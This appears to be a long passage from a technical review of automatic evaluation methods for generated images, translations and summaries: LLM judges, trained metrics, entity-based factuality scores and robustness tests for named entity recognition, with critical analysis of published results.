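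The verdicts changed with the instructions. For one picture of a dresser with six drawers, a model counted the drawers correctly when asked only to count, but rejected the picture when given the option to reject it. Some models gave a generator nearly the right average score while disagreeing with people about individual images, because wrong passes and wrong fails cancelled out. Every combination of model and instructions also understated the difference between the two generators, by 7.5 to 25.0 points relative to people's judgments. When Li and colleagues added a third generator, Z-Image, all four combinations they tried ranked it and FLUX.2-dev in the opposite order from people.

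Larger commercial models didn't solve the problem. On clover pictures whose leaflets people could count, GPT-5.5 gave the right number only 59.92% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human labels less than GPT-5.5 did.

The human labels also have a weakness, because part of the gap they show between the generators depends on which pictures the annotators consider countable. Li and colleagues did the labelling themselves and judged only 15.56% of FLUX.2-dev's traffic-light pictures countable, compared with 87.78% of Qwen-Image's. Two annotators agreed on whether a traffic-light picture was countable 85.56% of the time.

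Two judges can agree because they share a mistake, as the reversed rankings of Z-Image show. *Blending Concepts* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 ranked the top five generators of visual metaphors in the same order, which makes the ranking more reliable but doesn't prove it correct. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) found only moderate agreement between two judges of scientific figures (correlations of 0.58 to 0.63 on 46 pairs of images) and notes that its scores still need checking against human ratings.

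### Whether the picture is good

An image can contain every requested object and still be ugly or badly drawn. Kamath and colleagues asked their annotators about image quality in a separate question, so that quality wouldn't influence their answers about the prompt. Lin and colleagues note that VQAScore doesn't evaluate aesthetics.

Preference scores such as ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 come closer to measuring quality. Researchers build them by training a model such as CLIP on people's choices between images made from the same prompt. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a single number mixes attractiveness, realism and match to the prompt, so a high score doesn't show which of these the image has. The scores seem least reliable for the match to the prompt. In Lin and colleagues' Winoground test, the three scores passed 12.8%, 6.8% and 4.0% of the examples, all below the 16.7% expected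 from random numbers. An attractive picture of a blue cube on a red sphere could easily win even if the prompt asked for a red cube on a blue sphere. The LAION aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, as *ReNO* (2024) explains.

A user who wants the best of several candidate images may therefore do better with VQAScore. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (2024) used it to choose among three to nine images per prompt, which raised human ratings two to three times as much as choosing by PickScore or ImageReward. But the benchmark tests how well images follow complicated prompts, so this result is little evidence of which score picks the better-looking image.

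Multimodal judges can grade an image's qualities separately, but some grades are more reliable than others. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), the judge's grades for relevance to the prompt and aesthetic quality matched people's about as well as people's matched one another's. The judge was clearly worse at grading visual defects, and its grades were too lenient on unreadable text, misaligned layouts and glitches at the edges of objects. A good grade from such a judge is decent evidence that a picture is relevant and attractive, but a person still has to check it for defects.

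## Scoring a single text

Researchers can score a translation by comparing it with one written by a person, much as they score a sharpened photograph by comparing it with a target image. They can also compare the translation with the original sentence, as VQAScore compares a picture with its prompt. For a long time they used a fixed formula for the comparison. Now they more often use a network trained on human ratings, or a large language model that takes the texts as input and outputs an assessment. Much of the evidence on these methods comes from translation, where people rate machine output for an annual competition.

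### Matching words by their features

Older formulas such as BLEU and chrF measure how much wording a translation shares with a reference translation. BLEU counts shared words and short phrases, and chrF counts shared short runs of characters. If the reference has "collapsed" and the translation has "fell", that word adds little or nothing to either score.

BERTScore, which dates from 2020, compares features instead. A frozen language encoder turns each word into a list of features that also depends on the surrounding words. For each word, BERTScore then finds the word in the other text with the highest cosine similarity:

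precision = average, over the words of the translation, of the similarity to the closest reference word

recall = average, over the words of the reference, of the similarity to the closest word in the translation

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "The old bridge collapsed", the translation is "The bridge fell", and the similarities are as follows (the numbers are made up):

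| | the | old | bridge | collapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **the** | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| **bridge** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| **fell** | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The highest values in the three rows are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.80, so precision is 0.90. The highest values in the four columns are 0.95, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.80, so recall is 0.80. Recall is lower because the translation has nothing close to "old". F1 is 0.85.

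Suppose the translation were instead "The bridge held", which means the opposite. Words with opposite meanings often occur in similar sentences, so an encoder may give them similar features. If "held" and "collapsed" have a similarity of 0.70 and nothing else changes, F1 only falls to 0.82, so reversing the meaning lowers the score less than leaving out an adjective does.

### Networks trained on human ratings

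COMET is trained to predict the ratings that people gave to earlier translations, so it learns which differences matter to human raters. The 2022 version, COMET-22, encodes the original sentence, the translation and the reference, and its final layers combine the three sets of features into one score. A related model, COMETKiwi, doesn't use the reference.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!", which it scores at 25%. A formula gives credit for the shared words "don't speak", but a trained network can learn from the ratings that naming the wrong language is a serious mistake.

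The ratings come from several protocols. In MQM, annotators mark each error, and a minor error generally carries a penalty of 1 point and a major one 5. In ESA, they mark the errors and then set a slider between 0% ("broken") and 100% ("perfect"). Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) at Google built MetricX-25, which predicts both kinds of rating. They replaced the part of the language model Gemma 3 that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, then trained the model on ratings from earlier competitions.

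WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs the competition. In 2022 the trained metrics did so well that *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) carried the subtitle "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust". Three years later the results were more mixed. Language models led at judging which of two translation systems was better overall, but for individual passages the top three groups in the ranking contained chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 (which also compares features), all ahead of the trained metrics.

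Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and don't fully explain it. That year's passages were longer and deliberately harder, and the languages included Maasai and Bhojpuri. A trained metric may do badly on texts unlike its training data, a problem chrF avoids because it isn't trained.

### Language models in the 2026 competition

An evaluator based on a language model can be very simple. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an entry to the 2026 competition in which GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, scores a translation given the original. The model isn't prompted to find errors or justify the score. They send up to 20 passages at a time to save money.

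Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, reprints some of the official results for eight language pairs. The table's passage column gives the correlation between differences in score and differences in human ratings, and the system column measures agreement with people about which of two translation systems is better.

| Evaluator | Type | Passages | Systems | Average |
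| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Language model, no reference | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Language model, no reference | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Language model, no reference | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET | Trained on ratings | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
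| BERTScore | Similarity of features | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Trained on ratings, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The two newest language models are well ahead, mostly on individual passages, where language models had trailed a year earlier. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, scored below both chrF and COMET-22 in *Hy-MT3*'s table, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that all evaluators based on language models clearly beat the conventional metrics. The advantage therefore depends on using a newer model.

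The ranking of the older metrics seems to depend a lot on the set-up. BERTScore was near the top for passages in 2025 and near the bottom in 2026. Between the two years, the organisers changed the languages, the measure of agreement and the references. According to WMT26 (2026), the new references were corrected machine translations or synthetic ones rather than human translations made from scratch. The comparison also disadvantages trained metrics, because COMET-22 was trained mostly on ratings collected between 2017 and 2019 and the table includes no version of MetricX.

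How much agreement with these ratings proves also depends on how carefully people made them. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had professional translators annotate errors again. Those following its most thorough procedure found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of theirs. The study then tested two automatic error detectors, a version of xCOMET and a judge based on GPT-4o. They covered 81% to 85% of the errors marked for WMT, but only 33% to 49% of those that the study's own annotators found. A detector can therefore look nearly complete because the people it is compared with missed the same things. (Coverage ignores false alarms, so even the higher figures don't show that the detectors were accurate.)

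#### Consistent scores and correct ones

Tencent also built its own judge, TransRubric, which lists the errors in a translation, with their type and severity, before giving a score from 0 to 100. In the WMT test, TransRubric running on Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 0.832, compared with 0.830 for the official entry using the same model. Listing the errors makes a score easier to check, but here it barely improved accuracy.

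*Hy-MT3* compares TransRubric with ten annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. For a typical translation, the standard deviation of the scores was 15.6 points across the ten people and 3.3 points across ten runs of TransRubric. *Hy-MT3* concludes that TransRubric is far more consistent than people, but it compares ten different people with one evaluator run ten times. A fairer test would have the same person score each translation repeatedly.

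Consistency also measures only reliability. To test validity, Tencent checked how often each rater preferred the same translation in a pair as a panel of experts who had revised the annotators' scores. TransRubric agreed with the experts on 59.9% of pairs. The ten annotators averaged 54.7%, though three of them did better than TransRubric. Neither figure is far above the 50% expected from guessing.

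### Checking the names in a summary

For summaries, the main worry is often whether the facts are right, and names are the easiest facts to check automatically. Nan and colleagues proposed a score of this kind in 2021. It uses a *named entity recogniser*, a network that marks the names of people, places, organisations and so on in a text. The recogniser, which stays frozen, lists the names in the summary and in the source document, and

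entity precision = names in the summary that also occur in the source / all names in the summary

A summary that mentions Paris when the source is about London gets a lower entity precision. But the score doesn't measure whether what the summary says about the entities is true. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a source which reports that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. The summary "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019" is false, but its entity precision is 100% because Ebola, the FDA and 2019 all occur in the source.

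The recogniser's own mistakes can also lower the score of a correct summary. Suppose the source begins "May resigned on Friday as leader of Britain" and the summary is "May has resigned as Britain's leader." The recogniser is set to list only people, places and organisations. In the source it takes "May" for the month and lists only Britain. In the summary it correctly lists both May and Britain. Only one of the summary's two names is on the source's list, so precision is 50%, although the summary is right. (Robustness tests of recognisers measure how often unfamiliar names or contexts cause such errors.)

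Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, avoid this error by running the recogniser only on the generated text and then searching the source for each name. A correct text can still lose marks if the recogniser mistakes an ordinary word for a name and the source doesn't contain that word. They also accept partial matches, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II", but "Michelle Obama" would match it too.

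They tested the score on 200 passages that language models had written, using Wikipedia articles as the source. The share of names missing from the article had a correlation of −0.77 with the factuality labels of an expert, who was one of the authors, and −0.46 with the majority vote of that expert and two paid workers. The score is therefore related to factual accuracy, but how strongly depends on which labels are right.

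The score does not measure whether the text is worth reading. The largest model tested, with 530 billion parameters, had an error of 33.3% when it chose its words partly at random and 20.9% when it always chose the likeliest next word, but the second method often made it repeat itself. One continuation repeats the same sentence about the American Cancer Society's estimates over and over.

Entity scores are also hard to compare across different kinds of text. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, used an entity score and an entailment score to evaluate texts that models had written from tables and other structured data. For the entailment score, a frozen model estimates whether one text implies another. Of the five datasets, Llama 2 13B got both its best entity score (0.95) and its worst entailment score (0.38) on the one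 about video games. The two scores are on different scales, so only the ranks can be compared. The entity score counts only types such as people, places and organisations, and descriptions of video games may contain few of these to get wrong. Within that dataset the two scores agree better, and both rank the same model first and the same model last out of twelve.

A name that doesn't appear in the source isn't always a mistake. Li and colleagues cite research on summaries in which more than half of the added names were factually correct. Useful background information therefore lowers the score, as invented names do.

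### Judges that overrule the answer key

A language model can check the whole claim, not just the names in it. For factual questions, researchers usually give the model the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and ask whether the two answers agree. This looks easy because the model doesn't have to answer the question itself.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges rely on the reference. The researchers replaced reference answers with wrong ones of the same type, such as another person's name, and wrote full-sentence answers to match both the original and the replacement. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A judge that follows the reference should accept "Mowgli's main enemy in The Jungle Book is Bing Russell" and reject Shere Khan. In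 the paper's printed example, the judge rejected Bing Russell and explained that the correct answer should be Shere Khan.

The table gives the share of correct verdicts on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, with randomly chosen replacements.

| Judge | Original reference and answer (should accept) | New reference, original answer (should reject) | New reference and matching answer (should accept) |
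| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.9% | 94.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 91.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.9% | 88.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.4% | 83.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 92.6% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o rejected almost three quarters of the answers that matched the new reference, most likely because the reference conflicted with what the model had learned in training. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues used a new reference that was consistent with what the judge had learned, accuracy was nearly the same as with the original. The problem was also worse when the replacement was a famous person rather than an obscure one.

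Better instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference cut its accuracy loss on NQ-Open from 37.3 points to 22.5. Asking it to reason step by step before answering raised the loss to 40.3 points, because the reasoning gave it another chance to draw on what it had learned in training. When the replacements were wrong but plausible, the same request reduced the loss from 13.0 points to 8.1.

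GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points of accuracy on any of the four datasets, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that all their judges lose substantial accuracy. Models trained to reason now mostly accept answers that match the reference, but this doesn't always make them better judges. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the small Qwen-3-4B accepted only 18% of matching answers, while its reasoning version accepted 93%. However, the reasoning version correctly rejected the original answer only 24% of the time, compared with 91% for the ordinary version. Their overall accuracy with the new references was therefore similar, at 55% for the ordinary version and 58% for the reasoning version.

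One could object that no real answer key names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, and that a judge is right to reject such a reference. The paper argues that facts change over time, so a correct reference may contradict what a judge learned, and that a judge told to grade by the reference should do so. The second point is sound, but the first is weaker because the judges lost the least accuracy on questions whose answers change quickly. With plausible replacement references on NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-70B still accepted 94% of matching answers, though GPT-4o accepted only 71%. The failure rates in the table are therefore much higher than an ordinary benchmark would produce.

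Always following the reference also causes errors, because answer keys contain mistakes and the judge will mark correct answers wrong wherever the key is wrong. It would be safer for the judge to grade by the reference and separately flag references that conflict with its own answer, so that a person can check them.

### Evaluators that choose or write what they score

Translation systems often produce several candidate translations and use an evaluator to pick one. Some keep the candidate with the highest score from a metric such as COMETKiwi. Others use *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which compares every candidate with the rest and keeps the one closest to them on average. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that translates a text, translates it again "to make it better", and has a language model choose the more accurate version.

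Using a metric to choose among candidate translations probably improves the output, but the metric's scores will overstate the gain. Suppose a system produces ten candidates for each sentence. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and so do the metric's errors, which are unrelated to quality. If both follow a bell curve, keeping the candidate with the highest score raises the average score by 2.2 points but the true quality by only 1.1. The rest of the increase comes from errors that happened to be favourable. The overstatement grows with 100 candidates, where the score rises by 3.5 points and the quality by 1.8. A second metric whose errors are unrelated to the first's would show only the true gain.

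*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that choose among candidates in these ways, and says that a later ranking by human evaluation will replace it. It doesn't estimate the size of the effect, which would depend on the number of candidates and on how closely the metric used to choose among them resembles the one used for scoring.

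A similar problem arises when a language model judges its own text. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that recent models, tested on tasks from Epoch AI's work, preferred their own output to better human work. Lee, Hwang and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which judges favoured their own text or that of closely related models, and others that found a preference for long answers, neat formatting and confident wording. A model's preference for its own text can arise because a model that makes a mistake based on something false it learned in training is likely to accept the same mistake when it grades. GPT-4o similarly graded by its own beliefs in the experiment with swapped references.

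The scores in *Hy-MT3* contain a possible example. TransRubric's verdicts there are the average of two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The report also scores the same translations with GEMBA, which uses a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. These are the average scores of the five best models that reason before translating:

| Translator | TransRubric | GEMBA |
| --- | --- | --- |
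| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 | 82.77 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 | 83.25 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.45 | 82.56 |

DeepSeek ranked first by two points on TransRubric, where it was one of the judges, and fourth on GEMBA, where it wasn't. This is at most weak evidence that judging its own translations helped DeepSeek, because the two metrics use different instructions and the GEMBA scores are so close together that their order means little. Among models that translated without reasoning first, DeepSeek ranked fifth on TransRubric and sixth on GEMBA, so any advantage there was small.

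A stronger judge may not solve this, since the models Epoch AI tested were among the best available. A judge from another developer helps if it makes different errors, but many models are trained on similar text and some are trained on one another's output. Researchers can also have people label a sample of the texts and use the labels to correct the judge's average.

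## Robustness tests for named entity recognition

A named entity recogniser, which some researchers use to check the names in a summary, can fail on names or sentences unlike those in its training data. Robustness tests measure this by changing the names in a test set, or the words around them, and scoring the recogniser again. A lower score shows a weakness in the recogniser only if the labels are still correct for the changed sentences. It indicates performance on new text in general only if nobody chose the changes for being hard. Frozen models usually help to make and select the changes, so they can violate both conditions.

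### The task and its F1 score

A recogniser marks each name in a text and gives its type, such as person, organisation or place. One test sentence describes someone working on the 12th floor of "Jim Henson Company Lot" at the "Guomao Bridge". The answer key lists both names as facilities, a type that covers buildings, roads and bridges. One recogniser marked "Jim Henson Company" as an organisation and "Guomao Bridge" as a facility. A name counts as correct only if its boundaries and type match the key, so the recogniser got only "Guomao Bridge" right.

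precision = correct names / names that the recogniser marked

recall = correct names / names in the answer key

F1 combines precision and recall by the same formula as in BERTScore. In this example, precision, recall and F1 are all 50%. If the recogniser had left the first name unmarked, precision would be 100%, recall 50% and F1 67%, so a wrong guess lowers F1 more than no guess does. Researchers normally add up the counts over the whole test before computing F1.

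### How RockNER changes a test

Lin and colleagues built RockNER in 2021 and applied it to OntoNotes, a collection of texts in which people have marked the names. The test part has 8,262 sentences and 7,433 names. The method works as follows:

1. BLINK, a frozen model, links each name to its entry in Wikidata, a public database. It links "Beijing" to entry Q956.
2. Look up the entry's class, in this case "big city".
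3. Collect other names in the same class, such as "Bari". (For people, combine first, middle and last names at random.)
4. Give the new names to the recognisers under test, each name alone as a one-name sentence, and keep only the names they get wrong.
5. Replace each name in the test with a random new name from its class.
6. Hide up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in a sentence and let BERT, a frozen language model, fill the gaps. Take words that BERT ranks between 100th and 200th, which makes the sentence unusual but usually still grammatical.
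7. Make several versions of the sentence this way, run the weakest recogniser, BLSTM-CRF, on all of them, and select versions that lower its performance.

The table gives the F1 scores of the six recognisers, multiplied by 100.

| Recogniser | Original test | New names | New context | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
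| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 83.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

These scores are out of date, because all six systems are from 2021 or earlier and current language models can do the task from written instructions, without special training. The design of the test still matters because later tests use the same components.

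New names lower recognisers' scores far more than new contexts do, and Lin and colleagues conclude that recognisers memorise names instead of working out from the sentence what a name refers to. Their conclusion has some support, since 68% of the distinct words in names in the original test also occur in names in the training data, and only 31% do after the swap. But the gap between the scores, 63.4 with new names and 87.2 with new contexts, partly reflects how they made the changes. They replaced 93% of the names but only about a tenth of all the words, and they filtered the names with the recognisers under test but the contexts only with the weakest one.

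Frozen models enter RockNER at four points, and each can spoil something different:

| Frozen model | What it does | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLINK | Finds the database entry for a name | A wrong link leads to a replacement of the wrong class |
| BERT | Proposes new context words | A new word can change what the name refers to |
| The recognisers under test | Decide which new names stay | The test has too many names that these recognisers find hard |
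| BLSTM-CRF | Decides which new contexts stay | The test has too many contexts that BLSTM-CRF finds hard |

Lin and colleagues reduced the first problem by removing wrong links and tidying the classes by hand. They report no human check of the finished sentences, so it is unclear how often the second problem occurs. Some swaps are at least awkward. For example, in a sentence about the first workday after the New Year holiday, "New Year" was replaced with "Restoration Day of the Independent Czech State".

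### Keeping only the hard names

If a recogniser can identify "Bari" from the name alone, it doesn't need the sentence, so filtering out such names gives a better test of whether it uses context. But RoBERTa-CRF's score of 63.4 then covers only the names that remain, and it understates how well the model does on new names in general.

Testing a recogniser only on names that it misses in isolation can greatly overstate its error rate. Suppose it reads 1,000 new names in full sentences and misses 200, a true error rate of 20%. When the names stand alone, it misses 300, including 150 of the 200 it missed in sentences. If the researcher keeps only the 300 names missed alone, the error rate in sentences is 50%. On the 700 discarded names, it is about 7%.

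Filtering can also make equally good recognisers look unequal. Suppose a second recogniser also misses 200 of the 1,000 names, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. It will miss about 60 (20%) of the 300 names selected using the first recogniser's failures. The first recogniser's error rate on the test will then be about two and a half times the second's.

RockNER used only BLSTM-CRF to select its contexts, so they may be harder for that model than for others. The new contexts lowered BLSTM-CRF's F1 by 7.3 points and that of the other five models by 4.6 to 5.5, as we would expect from this selection. But BLSTM-CRF also lost the most on new names, so it may simply be the most fragile of the six.

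#### Fifty tries at a mistake

Another way to select hard cases is to try many changes on each sentence and keep the worst. *Breaking BERT* (Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij, 2021) tried up to 50 random replacements of the same type for each name that a recogniser had got right. On news articles, at least one replacement caused an error for 97.5% of the names.

With 50 tries, this figure can be high even if the recogniser handles most new names correctly. If each replacement had a 7% chance of causing a mistake, independently of the others, at least one of the 50 would do so 97% of the time (1 − 0.93⁵⁰). The true rate is probably higher than 7%, since mistakes tend to cluster in difficult sentences, but we can't tell how much higher from the 97.5%.

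Selecting replacement names by their results can raise a score as well as lower it. *What's in a Name?* (Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues, 2020) tests coreference resolution, the task of finding all the words in a text that refer to the same person, such as "Chris Hill" and "he". For each text, the researchers tried 50 random names of the same gender and recorded the best and worst results. F1 was 76.5 with the original names, 60.9 with the worst choice for each text and 87.9 with the best. Depending on which result a paper reported, new names would appear to lower F1 by about 16 points or raise it by about 11.

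Trying many names can exaggerate a weakness but doesn't create one, because a model that ignores the choice of name would make the same predictions however many names the researcher tried. Here, the model's predictions stayed the same under all the swaps in only 13% of the texts. A question-answering model in the same study came close to ignoring the choice of name, as its F1 went from 82.0 to 81.9 with ten tries per question.

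### Filtering changes by similarity

A recogniser can also lose marks when an edit to the test sentence changes the correct label. *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (Chen, Neves and Solorio, 2023) gives an example in which the word "rackets" shows that "Wilson" is a company. Replacing "rackets" with "guidance" makes Wilson a person. The original answer key still labels Wilson an organisation, so a recogniser that correctly labels it a person loses a mark.

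Researchers usually try to prevent this with a similarity filter. A frozen encoder turns the original and the changed sentence into features, and the researcher discards the change if the cosine similarity is below a threshold. Dirkson and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder with a threshold of 0.8. Besides swapping names, they changed the words around them:

1. Delete each context word in turn and measure how much this lowers the recogniser's score for the right type. Start with the word that matters most.
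2. Look up as many as 50 synonyms for it and keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Discard any synonym that takes the sentence below the similarity threshold.
4. Use a synonym that makes the recogniser get the name wrong. If none does, use the one that comes closest and go on to the next word.

On the news articles, changing words made the recogniser get 36% of the names completely wrong and another 51% partly wrong. More than three quarters of the successful attempts changed only one word.

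Some of the replacement words were not synonyms. In the phrase "to vie for top UN post", the method replaced "vie" with "existence", because "vie" is French for "life". Four PhD students rated samples of the sentences, but only for grammar, and they often disagreed. No one assessed whether the sentences kept their meaning or whether the answer key was still correct.

In named entity recognition, whether a change preserves a sentence's meaning is a separate question from whether it preserves the correct labels. Dirkson and colleagues point out that "Tokyo is the capital of China" is false but still a fair test, because a recogniser should identify "China" as a country. One of their swaps replaced the U.S. with the village of Tavildara, which changes the meaning a great deal but keeps the entity type, location. In the Wilson example, by contrast, one new word changes the correct answer. A filter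 based on overall similarity could therefore reject the Tavildara swap and accept the Wilson change.

#### How often people reject the changes

The best evidence from human raters comes from other tasks, mainly classifying reviews as positive or negative. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether the changes kept the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues wanted.

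Morris and colleagues then adjusted the thresholds of the first attack, TextFooler, until people generally agreed that the new text kept the original meaning. This required a minimum similarity of 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the old and new sentences. They also rejected any change that a grammar checker flagged. On five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. They conclude that the classifiers are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning.

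That conclusion is probably too generous, because a strict filter also rejects changes people would accept. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, ran both versions of the attack on newer classifiers and had five people judge up to 100 successful changes in each setting. The middle column below shows an estimate of how often TextFooler succeeded with a change people accepted.

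| Texts | TextFooler succeeds | TextFooler succeeds and people accept the meaning | Strict version succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets, offensive or not | 75.4% | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Tweets, hateful or not | 69.1% | 27.0% | 2.6% |
| Film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 0.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 0.3% |

For film reviews, the loose filter more than doubles the success rate supported by human judgments, and the strict filter misses nearly all of it. The participants applied a lower bar than Morris and colleagues did because they were told to ignore typos and grammar, but that can hardly explain a gap between 41.5% and 0.3%. Herel and colleagues say that up to 70% of the changes should be discarded, but their own figures for Yelp imply 92%.

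#### Fooling the filter

No similarity threshold works well if the encoder gives opposites similar features. Herel and colleagues found that the Universal Sentence Encoder gave "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 to "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 to "This movie is so tasty". They blame training that relies largely on surrounding text, which opposites often share. They make the same criticism of BERTScore, which some attacks use as their filter.

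*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) explains what this means for robustness tests. In one example, a model has to decide whether a second sentence follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side." It correctly accepts "Two men are sitting down." The altered version is "Two women are standing down", which the model correctly rejects. The similarity between the two versions is 0.93, so the filter wrongly passes the change, and the test counts the model's correct new answer as an error.

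To see how common this is, Morris attacked the filters themselves, replacing at least three words in a sentence with their opposites and checking whether the similarity stayed above the threshold. At any given threshold, ordinary synonym attacks on the tested models succeeded more than twice as often. Morris takes this as a sign that most of the errors found in robustness tests are real. This evidence is indirect because Morris compared the success rates of two separate attacks and didn't measure what share of the supposed synonym swaps change the meaning. Herel and colleagues had people rate such changes, and in all four of their datasets the raters rejected more than half of TextFooler's successful ones.

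### Labels checked by people

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) relies on people to judge whether each change to a test sentence is fair. GPT-4o makes 17 kinds of change to existing sentences, such as adding a spelling mistake, making a verb passive or using names from a region that is often underrepresented in training data. Four people then check each changed sentence in two rounds. In the first, they reject it if it lacks the intended change or doesn't read fluently. In the second, they answer the test question again without seeing the old answer. If the correct answer has changed, the answer key is updated, and if it has become unclear, the sentence is dropped. For most kinds of change, 70% to 90% of the sentences passed the first round, so even a capable language model wrote a good number of unusable sentences.

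*FLUKE* reports a score called unrobustness:

U = 100 × average over the sentences of | score after the change − score before the change |

In named entity recognition, each sentence's score is its F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. The table gives U for eight models on about 100 Wikipedia sentences for each kind of change.

| Model | Names from other regions | Capital letters | Spelling | Average of all 17 |
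| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 25.1 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-2 | 27.6 | 19.3 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| T5 | 29.0 | 13.1 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 26.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 27.0 | 15.3 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 22.0 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27.8 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 13.0 |

New names again have the largest effect, with U averaging 25.8 across the models. U counts improvements as well as losses, so it doesn't measure the same thing as RockNER's fall in F1, and the result isn't simply a milder version of RockNER's. If 15 sentences out of 100 go from entirely right to entirely wrong and 10 go the other way, U is 25 while the average score falls by only 5 points. In most of the cases where the new names made a difference, they were easier for the models than the old ones. Otmakhova and colleagues count improvements on purpose, because a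 model that relies on content shouldn't do better or worse when the names change, and this is a reasonable definition of robustness.

U also means little without the original F1 next to it, because a recogniser that never marks anything gets the same score before and after every change, and so a perfect U of 0. Some of DeepSeek R1's 13.0 may come from the model's own variation, since a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The table of results has no row for unchanged text, but running every original sentence twice would show how large this variation is.

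GPT-4o wrote the changes and was also one of the eight models tested, which could have given it an advantage. Otmakhova and colleagues checked for this by comparing how well it wrote each kind of change with how well it handled that kind, and found no clear relation. Its average U on name recognition is also close to the middle of the eight. These results are reassuring but don't rule out a small advantage. All eight models are also well behind current models.

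### Measuring whether each change keeps the meaning

Robustness studies tend to use their own code for changes such as typos and paraphrases, so "typos" may mean different changes in different papers. In *perturber*, published in October by IBM Research, Tran (2026) offers a shared collection of 68 changes and measures how well each one preserves meaning. A frozen language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judges whether the original and changed texts mean the same. Tran also counts how many characters changed, since the model would rightly accept a change that did almost nothing.

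Changes to layout, quotation marks and similar details kept the meaning every time, and changes to words, such as typos and synonyms, kept it 74% of the time. The average was 0.67 over all the changes meant to be harmless and 0.15 over those that deliberately alter the content, so the judge can tell the two groups apart. The measurements also revealed two faults in the tool, which Tran corrected.

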